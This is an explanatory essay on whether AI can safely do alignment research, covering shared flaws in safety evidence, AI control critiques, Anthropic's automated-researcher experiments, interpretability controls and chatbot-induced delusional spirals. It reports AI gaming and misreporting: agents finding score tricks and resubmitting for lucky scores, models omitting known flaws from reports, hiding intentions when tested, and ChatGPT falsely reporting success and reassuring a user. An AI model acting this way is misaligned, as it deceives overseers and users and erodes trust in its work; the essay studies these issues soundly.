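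Some of these reasons are stronger than others. The effect of training on approval has some experimental support, although the best-known experiment had serious flaws. Si and colleagues also found that experts overrated research ideas from a language model more than ideas from people, which is roughly what Bowkis and colleagues would predict. But the revealing file name is easy to prevent once somebody has thought of it, and a second AI could look for similar leaks. Arguments beyond human understanding would be a problem only with models that don't exist yet.

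Automation could also make some errors easier to find. Human reviewers rarely rerun the experiments in a paper, whereas agents could rerun all of them. Nobody has directly compared how many errors survive review in AI-made and human-made alignment research. Automation could be more dangerous even if the error rates were equal, because an early error in a measure of success would spread to every later study that optimized for that measure.

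### Ten studies with one assumption in common

An overall safety assessment can be badly wrong even if no single study contains a mistake. The following invented figures illustrate how.

Suppose ten studies each test whether a system is safe. A safe system passes each study with probability 0.9 and an unsafe one with probability 0.3. Before seeing any results, the researcher thinks the system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. It then passes all ten. To update her estimate, she uses Bayes' rule:

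odds that it is unsafe = earlier odds × (probability of these results if unsafe ÷ probability if safe)

If the studies are independent, each pass divides the odds that the system is unsafe by three. Ten passes divide them by 3¹⁰, or 59,049, which leaves about a 0.002 percent chance that it is unsafe.

Now suppose all ten studies rely on the same assumption, such as that the system can't tell when someone is testing it. There is a 10 percent chance that the assumption is false, and in that case even an unsafe system passes each study with probability 0.9. The probability that an unsafe system passes all ten is then:

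0.9 × 0.3¹⁰ + 0.1 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.035

A safe system passes all ten with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.349. The chance that the system is unsafe is therefore 0.035 ÷ (0.035 + 0.349), or about 9 percent. This is more than 5,000 times the first estimate, even though the ten results are the same.

| Studies passed | Chance it is unsafe, if studies are independent | Chance it is unsafe, with the shared assumption |
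|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 29% |
| 3 | 3.6% | 12% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 9.4% |
| 10 | 0.002% | 9.1% |
| 100 | practically zero | 9.1% |

After about five studies, she learns almost nothing from more of the same kind, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the assumption. One study that did not depend on it, with the same pass rates of 0.9 and 0.3, would lower the risk from 9.1 to 3.2 percent. But if she had treated the first ten studies as independent, she would see no reason to run it.

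The size of the effect depends on how likely an unsafe system is to pass each study when the assumption is false. If that probability is 0.6 instead of 0.9, the chance that a system is unsafe after ten passes is only about 0.2 percent. She would still have underestimated the risk about a hundredfold, but many people would consider 0.2 percent a much smaller problem than 9 percent.

Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that all rely on one theory of how AI agents behave. Researchers could notice that connection by reading the papers. Other connections are harder to see, because they may come from the agents' training or from biases that all the human reviewers share. The connections can also change. If a new model learned to influence its own training, every study that had ruled this out would become unreliable at once.

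An agent could pick out a few key studies so that people had less to combine, but people would then have to trust its choice. Bowkis and colleagues note that engineers and forecasters already have ways of representing connected evidence. These help more with connections that somebody has identified than with those nobody has noticed.

One reader of the paper pointed out that banks made this mistake before the 2008 financial crisis. They priced bundles of loans using a formula that depended on how often borrowers would default together, which they had estimated from years when house prices only rose. The formula fitted the data well, and careful checking against the same data would not have exposed the problem.

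### Whether trial and error would help

Scientists have often judged badly, but science has still advanced because later experiments or failures exposed their mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues think this correction works well in physics, where hypotheses are easy to test, and less well in psychology. They argue that nobody can rely on it in alignment. If an overall safety assessment is too optimistic, a company may deploy a dangerous model before anyone finds the error, and the failure that reveals it could be catastrophic.

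Some people think alignment is easier because companies have released models that misbehaved, learned from them and done better with the next ones, much as engineers learn from a bridge that falls down. Bowkis and colleagues accept that misbehaviour in current models is often easy to catch, since the models tend to reveal their intentions in their written reasoning or do something obviously deceptive, but they doubt that this will last.

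For trial and error to fail, some generation of models would have to be able to cause a catastrophe before earlier models had shown the same flaw in a less harmful way. This could happen if the flaw appears only when a model has real power, or if models behave well whenever they suspect a test. Small failures also help only if people interpret them correctly. A company that trains a model to stop admitting its bad intentions may think it has removed the intentions. Nobody can observe models that don't exist yet, so this premise is a judgement about the future, and reasonable people disagree widely about how much weight to give it.

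### Wentworth and Demski on plausible but wrong work

In early 2025, more than a year before the paper, the alignment researcher John Wentworth made a similar argument in a critique of AI control, which is research on how to use AI systems safely even if they are trying to subvert their overseers. AI control mainly guards against deliberate deceit by the first AIs able to transform research. Wentworth argued that such deceit was less likely to kill people than a plausible but wrong answer from one of these AIs about how to align a much stronger one.

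In Wentworth's account, a company's alignment team asks its AI how to make a superintelligence safe. The AI proposes a solution that sounds right, and the team goes ahead with it despite having no superintelligence to test it on. Asking the AI to find faults in its own proposal may not help, because reassuring arguments with subtle holes are easier to find than a real solution, and the AI may give the team those instead. Even if someone correctly confirms that the AI is not scheming toward a hidden goal, it can still be wrong.

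Wentworth illustrated this with AI-generated pictures of "baby peacocks", which show tiny birds with fanned-out tails. Real peacock chicks look nothing like that. Someone who has never seen one can't tell this from the pictures, so at some point somebody has to look at a real chick.

Abram Demski, who also works on the theory of alignment, took up the argument in February 2025. Demski had been asking language models to help with mathematical research and kept getting proofs that assumed what they were supposed to prove. Newer models' proofs had the same fault, but it took longer to find. Demski also described a developer who was thrilled by a tool that built whole applications, but became steadily less impressed over the next few hours. Demski expected later systems to have faults that took months or years to show.

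Models have since become far better at proofs, so Demski's main example is out of date. But Wentworth had already predicted that AIs would make real breakthroughs in fields where people could check the results and still produce plausible nonsense about alignment. This follows from how training works, since graders can reward the truth only where they can recognise it. The prediction is hard to test, though, because any success can be attributed to the field being easy to check. Forecasts would be a fairer test, since people can't check them when the model makes them but can later.

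One critic objected that an AI whose ideas sound good but don't work is simply a weak AI, and should be no better at building a superintelligence than at aligning one. Demski replied that developers can quickly test whether a change makes a model more capable, and discard it if it doesn't. The changes they keep may have harmful effects that appear only later. This is a good answer because it requires only that some kinds of work get faster feedback than others, which is clearly true.

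The same critic doubted that convincing errors mattered much, since a company in a hurry would build a superintelligence even if its AI admitted that it couldn't make one safe. That may be true of a reckless company, but a careful one would be more likely to stop if its AI said "I don't know", so convincing errors are especially dangerous to the people trying hardest to avoid a disaster.

Wentworth's claim that such errors are more likely than deliberate deceit to lead to disaster is a personal estimate, unsupported by data. Control researchers replied that a scheming model could also sabotage alignment research, so scheming would be worth a lot of effort to prevent even if it were not the most likely problem. The two dangers also overlap. A model good enough to do expert research will often know when its work is poor, as Greenblatt's models apparently did when they admitted to flaws they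 had left out of their reports. Whether leaving out known flaws counts as deceit depends on whether deceit requires a long-term plan.

### Carlsmith's more hopeful analysis

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (April 2025), thinks people have "a real shot" at doing it. Carlsmith's aim is an AI that can safely do alignment research at least as well as the best human experts, which is more modest than a proven method for aligning superintelligence. People could then use that AI to work on the rest of the problem much faster.

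Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. For some work, they only have to check whether a number went up, such as a model's score on a test. In ordinary science, they ask less definite questions, such as whether an experiment was well designed or which hypothesis fits the data, but new experiments and mathematics help answer them. In what Carlsmith calls conceptual research, people can only think and argue. Philosophy is one example. Predicting the distant future is another, because the answer arrives too late to be useful. People have a much worse record of reaching agreement in these subjects.

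Much alignment research is ordinary science on this definition. Researchers have trained models on insecure code and found that the models then misbehaved in unrelated ways. They have also planted hidden objectives in models and tested whether auditors could find them. In some ways they are better placed than biologists, because they can examine every part of a model and run experiments at the speed of a computer. Carlsmith therefore expects people to judge this work about as well as they judge biology or physics.

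Conceptual alignment research includes identifying new dangers and developing methods that nobody can test yet. Carlsmith also puts safety assessments at least partly in this category, because someone has to combine different kinds of evidence into one estimate of the risk. Bowkis and colleagues agree on this point.

Carlsmith proposes automating the experimental work first and using it to learn how far people can trust AI on the conceptual work. For example, researchers could take recent results in string theory that a model has never seen and test whether physicists from other specialities can use the model to reach them. They could also train a model on easy problems, measure how well it does on harder ones they can still check, and use this to estimate how well it will do on problems they can't check.

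Carlsmith also points out that people usually judge a piece of work partly by who produced it and how. A manager who knows that an employee is honest only needs to check for innocent mistakes. People have less of this background knowledge about AI systems, but they could get more by studying how the systems behave and what happens inside them.

Alignment researchers may be able to borrow methods for judging AI's work from other industries. A drug company that wants AI to do biology, for example, also has to know whether the work is good. Carlsmith gives three reasons why this might not be enough. The most important is that alignment research, especially the conceptual part, may be harder to judge than work in other sciences. The methods might also arrive too late, and mistakes in alignment could do far more harm. If an AI's bad advice ruins a training run, the company can start again, but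 it may not be able to recover from a critical flaw in a safety assessment.

One critic argued that ordinary science contains more conceptual work than Carlsmith's division suggests, and gave an example from neuroscience. Some sources report that nerve cells reabsorb certain signalling chemicals in about 1 millisecond, and others report 10. Repeating the two experiments would produce the same two figures. The critic thinks the lower figure measures how long the chemical takes to drift out of the gap between the cells, and that the researchers wrongly assumed the chemical left mainly by reabsorption.

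Carlsmith replied that once somebody suggests this explanation, an experiment can test it, so the question still belongs to ordinary science. The critic answered that people can check an AI's claim that something is missing from a paper, but not its claim that nothing is missing. That seems right, and errors of omission pose the same difficulty. The critic's point narrows the difference between Carlsmith and Bowkis and colleagues. If alignment experiments often rest on an unstated assumption about what they measure, much automated experimental work will be harder to judge than Carlsmith hopes. Still, more experiments of different kinds would give researchers more chances to notice that two results don't fit together, which is how the neuroscience problem was found.

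### Would decision-makers believe the evidence?

The most important published reply to Bowkis and colleagues is that people would not be so easily convinced. Managers who know that AI-made research often contains hidden errors will give it less weight, so a million impressive AI papers might change their minds only as much as a few thousand human ones. On this view, the main harm is wasted effort. People would stay close to their initial beliefs, and someone who started with different ones might mistake this for overconfidence.

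This is a good reply to any version of the argument in which people take AI research at face value. Whether it also works against the problem of shared assumptions depends on how people discount the evidence. Suppose the researcher in the ten-study illustration distrusts AI-made studies, so she treats each pass as only 1.2 times as likely from a safe system as from an unsafe one, instead of three times. After ten passes, she estimates a 14 percent chance that the system is unsafe, which is more cautious than the correct 9 percent. But after 100 passes, her estimate falls to about 1 in 80 million, while the correct figure is still 9 percent.

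Giving each study less weight protects a reader from being misled only while there are few studies, and AI can produce a great many. She also needs to limit how much the studies can change her mind in total, with a stricter limit the more likely they are to share a flaw. People can do this if they think of it, but they have to estimate the chance of a flaw nobody has found.

We have some evidence about how much people discount in practice. METR gave little weight to the staff survey in Anthropic's risk report, which is consistent with the reply, but METR was an outside reviewer looking for weaknesses. Shaw and Nave's participants often accepted faulty answers even with a bonus and feedback. A company deciding whether to release a model would have more expertise than those participants, but also a strong financial reason to believe the model was safe.

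One reader thought Bowkis and colleagues were criticising a naive plan to test each new model, when the real hope is that AI will develop a complete theory of how intelligent systems behave. Such a theory would help if people could test its predictions, but somebody would still have to judge whether it applied to a model more capable than any they had tested. An engineer who works on verifying physical AI systems replied that part of the judgement is easier to check than Bowkis and colleagues suggest. Engineers can measure how many of the relevant situations a test has covered, and they have methods for finding ones they overlooked. The engineer agreed that these methods do not show whether a proxy is relevant or how to combine connected pieces of evidence.

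### Which premises carry the argument?

Almost everyone in this debate accepts that people have to judge alignment by proxies. It is less certain that AI's errors are harder to spot than human ones, but the conclusion can hold even if they aren't, because ordinary errors can also make a safety assessment wrong. The argument depends much more on the claims that most of the evidence is flawed at once and that no survivable failure would reveal the flaws in time. If either claim is false, people would probably discover their error before it caused a catastrophe.

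Researchers can already gather some evidence on shared flaws. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having one team use an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers while another team, with AI help, tries to find them. If reviewers reliably found errors that affected many papers at once, that would weaken the argument, although planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones. The argument would also be weaker if models from different developers made largely different mistakes, since one model could then check another's work.

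The track record of safety assessments could also provide evidence. Before releasing a model, a company could record how often it expected each kind of misbehaviour, then compare those estimates with what users encountered. If the estimates stayed accurate over several generations of models, including for behaviour that no test had covered, it would be more reasonable to trust the next estimate. The record would be weaker evidence about a model that could do things none of its predecessors could, which is the kind of model that mainly worries Bowkis and colleagues.

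## What has alignment research done with AI shown so far?

AI agents have done some alignment research with little human help, on problems where a score shows whether they succeeded. Anthropic published two such experiments in 2026. Neither involved the hard-to-check judgements that worry Bowkis and colleagues, but both show what agents can do once somebody has decided how to measure success. The results are less clear in interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings. AI now writes many of the explanations in this field, and some explanations that looked convincing have failed simple checks.

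### A weak teacher and a strong student

People may one day have to supervise AI systems that are better than they are at the work being supervised. Scalable oversight refers to methods that help people judge AI work too difficult for them to judge unaided. Researchers cannot yet test these methods on a superhuman system, so they use a small model in place of people and a larger one in place of the AI. The small model labels a set of examples, with many mistakes, and researchers train the large model on those labels. The large model might reproduce the mistakes or perform better than the small one.

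Researchers measure the result as the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (strong model's score after weak teaching − weak model's score) ÷ (strong model's score after training on correct answers − weak model's score)

Suppose the weak model gets 60 percent of questions right, and the strong model would get 80 percent if it learned from correct answers. If the strong model instead learns from the weak model's answers and gets 65 percent, the PGR is 0.25. If it gets 80 percent, the PGR is 1.

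In the April experiment described in Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better ways for a weaker model to teach a stronger one. Their main test task was judging which chatbot answers people prefer. Each agent could train models, read the others' findings and send its predictions to a separate computer, which returned a score called performance gap recovered (PGR). Two human researchers had reached a PGR of 0.23 after spending seven days improving four published methods. The agents reached 0.97 after five more days and a combined 800 hours of work, which cost about $18,000.

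Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, then tested the agents' two best methods on other subjects. The best one scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which was still twice the human baseline. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made performance on code worse. The researchers explain that this method relied heavily on the strong model's own first guesses, which were much worse for code.

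A trial on Claude Sonnet 4, using the system Anthropic uses to train its products, produced no significant improvement. Anthropic describes the method tested as the agents' most effective, but according to the technical report, it was one that had scored 0.78. Wen and colleagues suspect that their way of drawing out what Sonnet 4 already knew was too crude. Because they made only one attempt, it's hard to tell whether the method was ineffective or the trial was flawed.

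The 0.97 figure should be discounted somewhat. The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked, and the best of many submissions partly reflects luck. Some agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. The researchers caught and disqualified these entries, but they had not predicted any of the tricks. The results on mathematics and code are therefore more informative than the 0.97, although the researchers adjusted the methods' settings for these new subjects.

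The human baseline was also modest, since the two people only tuned existing methods while the agents could invent new ones. Even so, the agents made progress on a real problem, at least for small models. A computer scored their results against answers they were not supposed to see, and part of the improvement carried over to another subject.

The experiment also bears on the worry that copies of one model will all come up with similar ideas. When the nine agents had no separate starting points, they quickly settled on similar ideas and made much less progress. Giving each agent its own vague hint, such as to try interpretability tools, was enough to prevent this. The fix is encouragingly simple, though agents that try different methods could still share a mistaken assumption about what counts as success.

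Wen and colleagues report that they could still understand the agents' methods, and that checking them took far less time than inventing them would have. They expect this to change if agents are rewarded only for results, which would reduce science to raising a score. For now, the claim that people understood the methods rests on the researchers' own judgement, as the PGR does not measure understanding.

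### Ten failures that already had benchmarks

In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) moved from one problem to ten in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. The ten were familiar kinds of bad behaviour, including sycophancy, deception, invented facts, leaks of private information and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to find a way to train the behaviour out of a small open model. Each attempt involved about half an hour of training, and a method counted only if it did not make the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

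The agents tried to raise their scores on three to five public benchmarks per failure. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated:

share of the gap closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

They combined the shares with a geometric mean, which for three benchmarks means multiplying the shares and taking the cube root. A method that closes 60 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and 5 percent on the third has an ordinary average of 42 percent but a geometric mean of 26 percent. The agents therefore had little to gain from fixing one benchmark and ignoring another.

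The top method for each of the ten failures also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models between 1.8 and 4.7 times larger. The researchers also tested the models with Petri, an automated auditor that holds conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and the trained models did better on almost every failure. Petri was the most independent of these checks because the researchers had used the unseen benchmark to choose which methods to test further. When agents worked on only one benchmark, their improvements did not generalise.

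For comparison, 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in AI safety proposed 30 ideas for seven of the failures. Each researcher had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures and had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct contest, because the people had one attempt and never saw a result. The agents made about 150 scored attempts per failure, and the best of many noisy scores is too high on average. If 150 methods are equally good and random scoring error has a standard deviation of 3 points, the top-scoring method will appear about 8 points better than it is. The best of four human ideas will appear only about 3 points better than it is.

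On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. Si and colleagues found that experts could barely tell from reading research ideas which ones would work, and the experts here seem to have had the same difficulty with their own ideas. Quick feedback may have helped the agents more than better ideas did. Starting agents from a human idea made no difference to their results, but this doesn't show that human ideas are useless, because all the agents had read the same research papers.

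A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods as cheating, and none of the methods the researchers reported was among them. Most of the 39 consisted of resubmitting the same model to try for a higher score by chance. The count excludes any cheating the monitor missed.

Another test came closer to the plan in which each model helps align the next. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which scores slightly higher than Sonnet 5 on Epoch AI's capabilities index. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a set of 2,400 training examples that brought the early version to 65 percent on the Petri audit. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 percent. But this time Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the Petri score itself, so Petri could not be an independent check. The early version had also received some alignment training beforehand.

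The researchers acknowledge that they studied only failures that public benchmarks or automated auditors can measure, and these are proxies for how a model behaves in use. They did not test whether the improvements last through further reinforcement learning or whether the training damaged abilities they hadn't measured. They also think researchers at leading companies, with more time and resources, might have proposed better ideas.

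In the version of the study on Anthropic's blog, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner write that an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works. In the paper they refer instead to "pre-specified benchmarks or evaluations". That wording is better because the results still depended on fallible judgement. People chose the ten failures and the benchmarks before the agents started, and language models graded some of the answers.

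### How to score an explanation

A neuron in a language model produces a number, called its activation, for each token (a short piece of text, often a single word) the model reads. Large models have too many neurons for people to describe by hand, so researchers show another language model the passages that activate a neuron most strongly and ask it what the passages have in common. The answer might be "mentions of Colorado".

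Such a description could easily sound right and be wrong, but researchers can test it by using it to make predictions. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested descriptions of neurons in the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in several ways. A second model, given only the description, predicted whether the neuron would fire on a given passage. It was right 95 percent of the time when the alternative was random text. In a harder test, the second model predicted the neuron's activation token by token, and the researchers switched the neuron off and used the predictions in its place. Where the neuron was strongly active, this repaired 73 percent of the repairable damage from switching it off. They also used descriptions to write new text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

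These tests are close to Ylikoski's idea of understanding as an ability to predict and control, and they don't depend on whether anyone finds the description satisfying. But a high score can still make a description seem better than it is. Suppose a neuron fires on 1 percent of passages, and predictions based on the description are right 95 percent of the time, both for passages where it fires and for passages where it doesn't. In 10,000 passages, the predictions will correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 495, so only about one flag in six will be right. It is also easy to tell passages about Colorado from random text, and it would be harder to predict which passages about Colorado activate the neuron.

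Anthropic has also trained models to explain activations directly. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues used one model to turn activations into English and another to turn the English back into activations. Training rewarded the pair for recovering the original activations, but did not explicitly reward truthful or readable explanations.

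The descriptions became more informative during training. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, they revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The researchers confirmed their findings with other methods. This was a sensible precaution because the two models could, in principle, settle on phrases that help them recover the numbers but mislead a person who reads them as English.

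### Explanations that failed a control

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues studied the sentences that most strongly activated neurons in BERT, an early language model from Google. A neuron's top sentences might clearly share one theme in one collection of text and a different theme in another. Each theme fitted the sentences it came from, so a researcher with only one collection would have had little reason to doubt it as an explanation of the neuron. Any collection covers only a narrow part of what people write, so the researchers checked their explanations by looking at another.

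By then, many researchers already doubted that neurons were the right unit for interpreting a model. Anthropic (2023) argued that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, because many neurons respond to mixtures of unrelated things. One neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rewrite a model's activity as a combination of features. There are many more features than neurons, but only a few are active at a time. These features often looked much clearer than neurons.

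As a control, researchers later applied sparse autoencoders to language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. The usual scores, including how well AI-written descriptions predicted the features, often failed to distinguish these models from trained ones. One possible reason is that the features reflected structure already in the text. A random network still responds similarly each time to the word "Paris", so a feature can pick the word out and a description can predict that feature accurately. The description is correct, but it reveals nothing about what training taught the model. Some features of the trained models clearly came from learning, but the average scores could not show how many.

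*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar failures from other methods, including some that intervene on the network. The title refers to neuroscientists who put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A type of analysis common at the time found activity that seemed to respond to the pictures, because a few of the thousands of locations in the scan will pass a test by chance. The paper proposes that researchers treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, state its uncertainty and test it against a specific alternative. For the researcher with the failed training run, one such test would be to give the language model the logs of a run that went well. If the model finds equally good signs of corrupted data there, its explanation of the failure has little support.

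### Are neurons understandable after all?

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had given up on neurons too soon. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimates that about 90 percent of these halves have one main job in a model called Qwen3-32B. About 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. In 2023, a project Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable, using an older model and weaker tools.

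Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the 90 percent figure comes from preliminary audits. The figure depends on how many weak activations one counts and on what qualifies as one job. Cammarata argues that jobs that seem unrelated usually develop from one another. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

That history is good evidence because Cammarata could follow the neuron through training. Without it, an inventive reader could probably find a link between almost any two subjects after the fact. A fair control would mix in pairs of subjects from different neurons and count how often the same reader found a link. Tigges and colleagues, also at Goodfire, used random directions in the network as a baseline, which is a way to check whether neurons are any tidier than arbitrary mixtures of them.

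The new claims do better than the old ones on the controls that exposed earlier mistakes. If a description can produce stronger activations than any found in a huge collection of text, it does more than summarise that collection. Random weights are also less of a concern for tests that switch neurons off and measure the harm, because an untrained network predicts text no better than chance and so has little performance to lose.

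Anthropic researchers Shone and Dunlap (2026) also used tests of this kind in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers of the model. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. This claim is narrower than Cammarata's, since a neuron could still contribute one concept in one passage and a different one in the next.

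One neuron makes the word "John" more likely in text about a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and in text about the author of the fourth Gospel. Someone who looked only at the passages that activate it would see two unrelated subjects and could miss that it promotes the same name in both. The AI-written description of when it activates did not mention "John". An explanation can therefore describe fairly well when a neuron fires but miss its effect on the model's output.

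Independent work supports part of the case. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons are as sparse a basis as the features of sparse autoencoders, meaning that researchers need no more neurons than features to account for what a model does. Sparsity is useful because an explanation with few parts is easier to follow.

Goodfire's sparsity figures came from a single model. Tigges and colleagues removed the weakest 92.2 percent of activations in the parts of the network they studied, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 percent. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, an outside group, inneratom-ai (2026), measured how many neurons 23 models needed when allowed the same rise in error. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest.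 The number needed still rose because larger models have many more neurons, as it did in all four families of ordinary models.

| Model family | Size (billions of parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0.27 to 27 | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

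Goodfire's model also looks less sparse when the count includes a part of the network that runs on every token, which Goodfire had left untouched. With that part included, the model keeps about 18 percent of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, not 8 percent. The group has not yet tested Cammarata's 90 percent figure.

It may be true both that most neurons have a short, accurate description and that nobody can yet follow how a large model reaches an answer. A reader with a perfect description of each of 286,000 neurons would still have to work out how they combine to produce one token. Someone who feels they have understood one neuron could easily come to feel they understand the whole network.

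Practical use is a harder test of an interpretability method than a tidy description, because the method can be compared with others that do the same job. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity searches but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find behaviours deliberately hidden in a model.

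The same work cast doubt on some progress in another part of the field, "unlearning," in which developers try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. They check the result by testing whether the model can still answer questions about that knowledge. Shone and Dunlap found that most of the methods they tested lowered the test scores as intended but seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

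### Work that still has no score

Alignment research done with AI has made measured progress mostly on problems that already had a test. Agents improved the teaching of small models and reduced ten known failures, and neuron descriptions can predict activations in the models people have tried. Cammarata concludes more broadly that the outlook for interpretability may be far better than people feared, but this is still mostly a judgement formed over many months of looking at neurons. It could well be right, and Cammarata previously believed the opposite, but no experiment has yet measured how much of a model's behaviour these descriptions let anyone predict. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that researchers wanted interpretability partly to anticipate harmful behaviour before it appeared in use. Accurate predictions on ordinary text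 are a weak test of whether it can do so.

Nobody can yet tell whether agents are good at alignment work that has no benchmark. Anthropic calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging". Chen and colleagues point out that agents have nothing to improve against when a failure is new or was too minor to attract attention in weaker models, and these may be the failures that matter most in a stronger model. Alignment researchers interviewed for Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* knew of no public benchmark for deciding whether a model is fit to do alignment research, and no consensus on what would be good enough.

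Researchers are coming to depend more on interpretability. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes how Anthropic's team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully breaking models down into understandable parts, towards work that could help with safety within about 18 months. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Auditors who can no longer rely on what a model writes will need explanations of its activations, and they will have to judge those explanations without the model's own words as a check.

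## How can a researcher test whether an insight is real?

In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter near Toronto, asked ChatGPT to explain the number pi. He spent 300 hours talking to it over the next three weeks and came to believe he had discovered a new kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting the internet. The New York Times reported in August that he had made no discovery, in an article that also ran in DT Next as *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*.

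Brooks had doubts throughout and asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, but it reassured him every time. When he wanted proof, it wrote programs to break encryption, made little progress and reported success anyway. The mathematician Terence Tao, who looked at the work for the newspaper, found that ChatGPT had mixed up the precise meanings of technical terms with looser ones. Brooks hadn't finished high school and couldn't have noticed this.

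He stopped believing in the discovery when he described it to a different chatbot, Google's Gemini, which put the chance that it was true close to zero. When reporters gave versions of Gemini and Claude an excerpt from the middle of the original conversation and asked for the next reply, both went along with the story much as ChatGPT had. This informal test suggests that Gemini rejected the claim because it was given the whole claim at once, without the build-up, and not simply because it was a more sceptical model.

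### Why asking again did not help

Nobody knows how common such cases are. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studied 19 people whose conversations with chatbots had harmed them. Nine had developed pseudoscientific theories, such as ways to travel faster than light. A language model, which agreed with human judges about 78 percent of the time, labelled 37.5 percent of the chatbots' messages as ascribing grand significance to the user or their ideas. The researchers recruited people who had been harmed, so these figures don't describe ordinary users.

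Even a perfectly logical person could go wrong in this way, according to simulations by Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. The simulated user starts out undecided about a claim. In each round she states an opinion, the chatbot looks at two facts and mentions one, and she updates her belief by Bayes' rule. Each fact points towards the truth with probability 0.6. An impartial chatbot picks a fact at random, so it misleads her 40 percent of the time. A sycophantic one picks a fact that supports what she just said. If her opinion is false, the chance that at least one of the two facts supports it is:

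1 − 0.6² = 0.64

This chatbot never tells her anything untrue, yet it supports her mistake 64 percent of the time. If she thinks it is impartial, she needs only 12 more misleading facts than sound ones to become 99 percent sure of something false. In the simulations, knowing that the chatbot might be sycophantic made this less likely but did not prevent it. No real people took part, so the simulations can't show how often this happens, but they help explain why 50 reality checks in one conversation can be worth little, since the same bias can affect every answer.

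### A guide for people who think they have a breakthrough

In 2025, a writer called eggsyntax posted *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* on the forum LessWrong as a guide for people in Brooks's position. Its warning signs include a model that confirms the breakthrough after a long conversation, praises the user as well as the idea, and helps combine several fields using newly invented terms. Another is that the user has never published peer-reviewed research on the subject.

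A researcher can first show a written summary of the idea to a capable model that has not discussed it, with memory and personal settings turned off. The request should not reveal whose idea it is, because models often reassure an author instead of criticising the work. The researcher should decide beforehand how much weight to give the answer. Taking a critical answer back to the original model is risky, because that model may persuade the researcher to dismiss it.

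The second step is to state a specific, quantitative hypothesis, publish a prediction and the planned analysis, and run an experiment that could prove the hypothesis wrong. The researcher should send scientists the shortest possible account only after doing this. Experiments don't quite apply in pure mathematics, so eggsyntax suggests getting feedback elsewhere.

A commenter objected that plenty of good science involves no hypothesis or experiment, and proposed asking whether the person knows the current state of the field. The objection is right, and the question is a good addition. But eggsyntax replied that people who have fooled themselves would assume any exception applied to them, which also seems right.

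Passing the first step proves little. Suppose 1 in 100 claimed breakthroughs is real, and a fresh model approves 90 percent of the real ones and 10 percent of the others. Out of 1,000 claims, it will approve 9 real ones and 99 false ones, so an approved claim has only about an 8 percent chance of being real. A rejection is much more informative, because a rejected claim has only about a 1 in 900 chance of being real.

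### Keeping the model's answer and one's own apart

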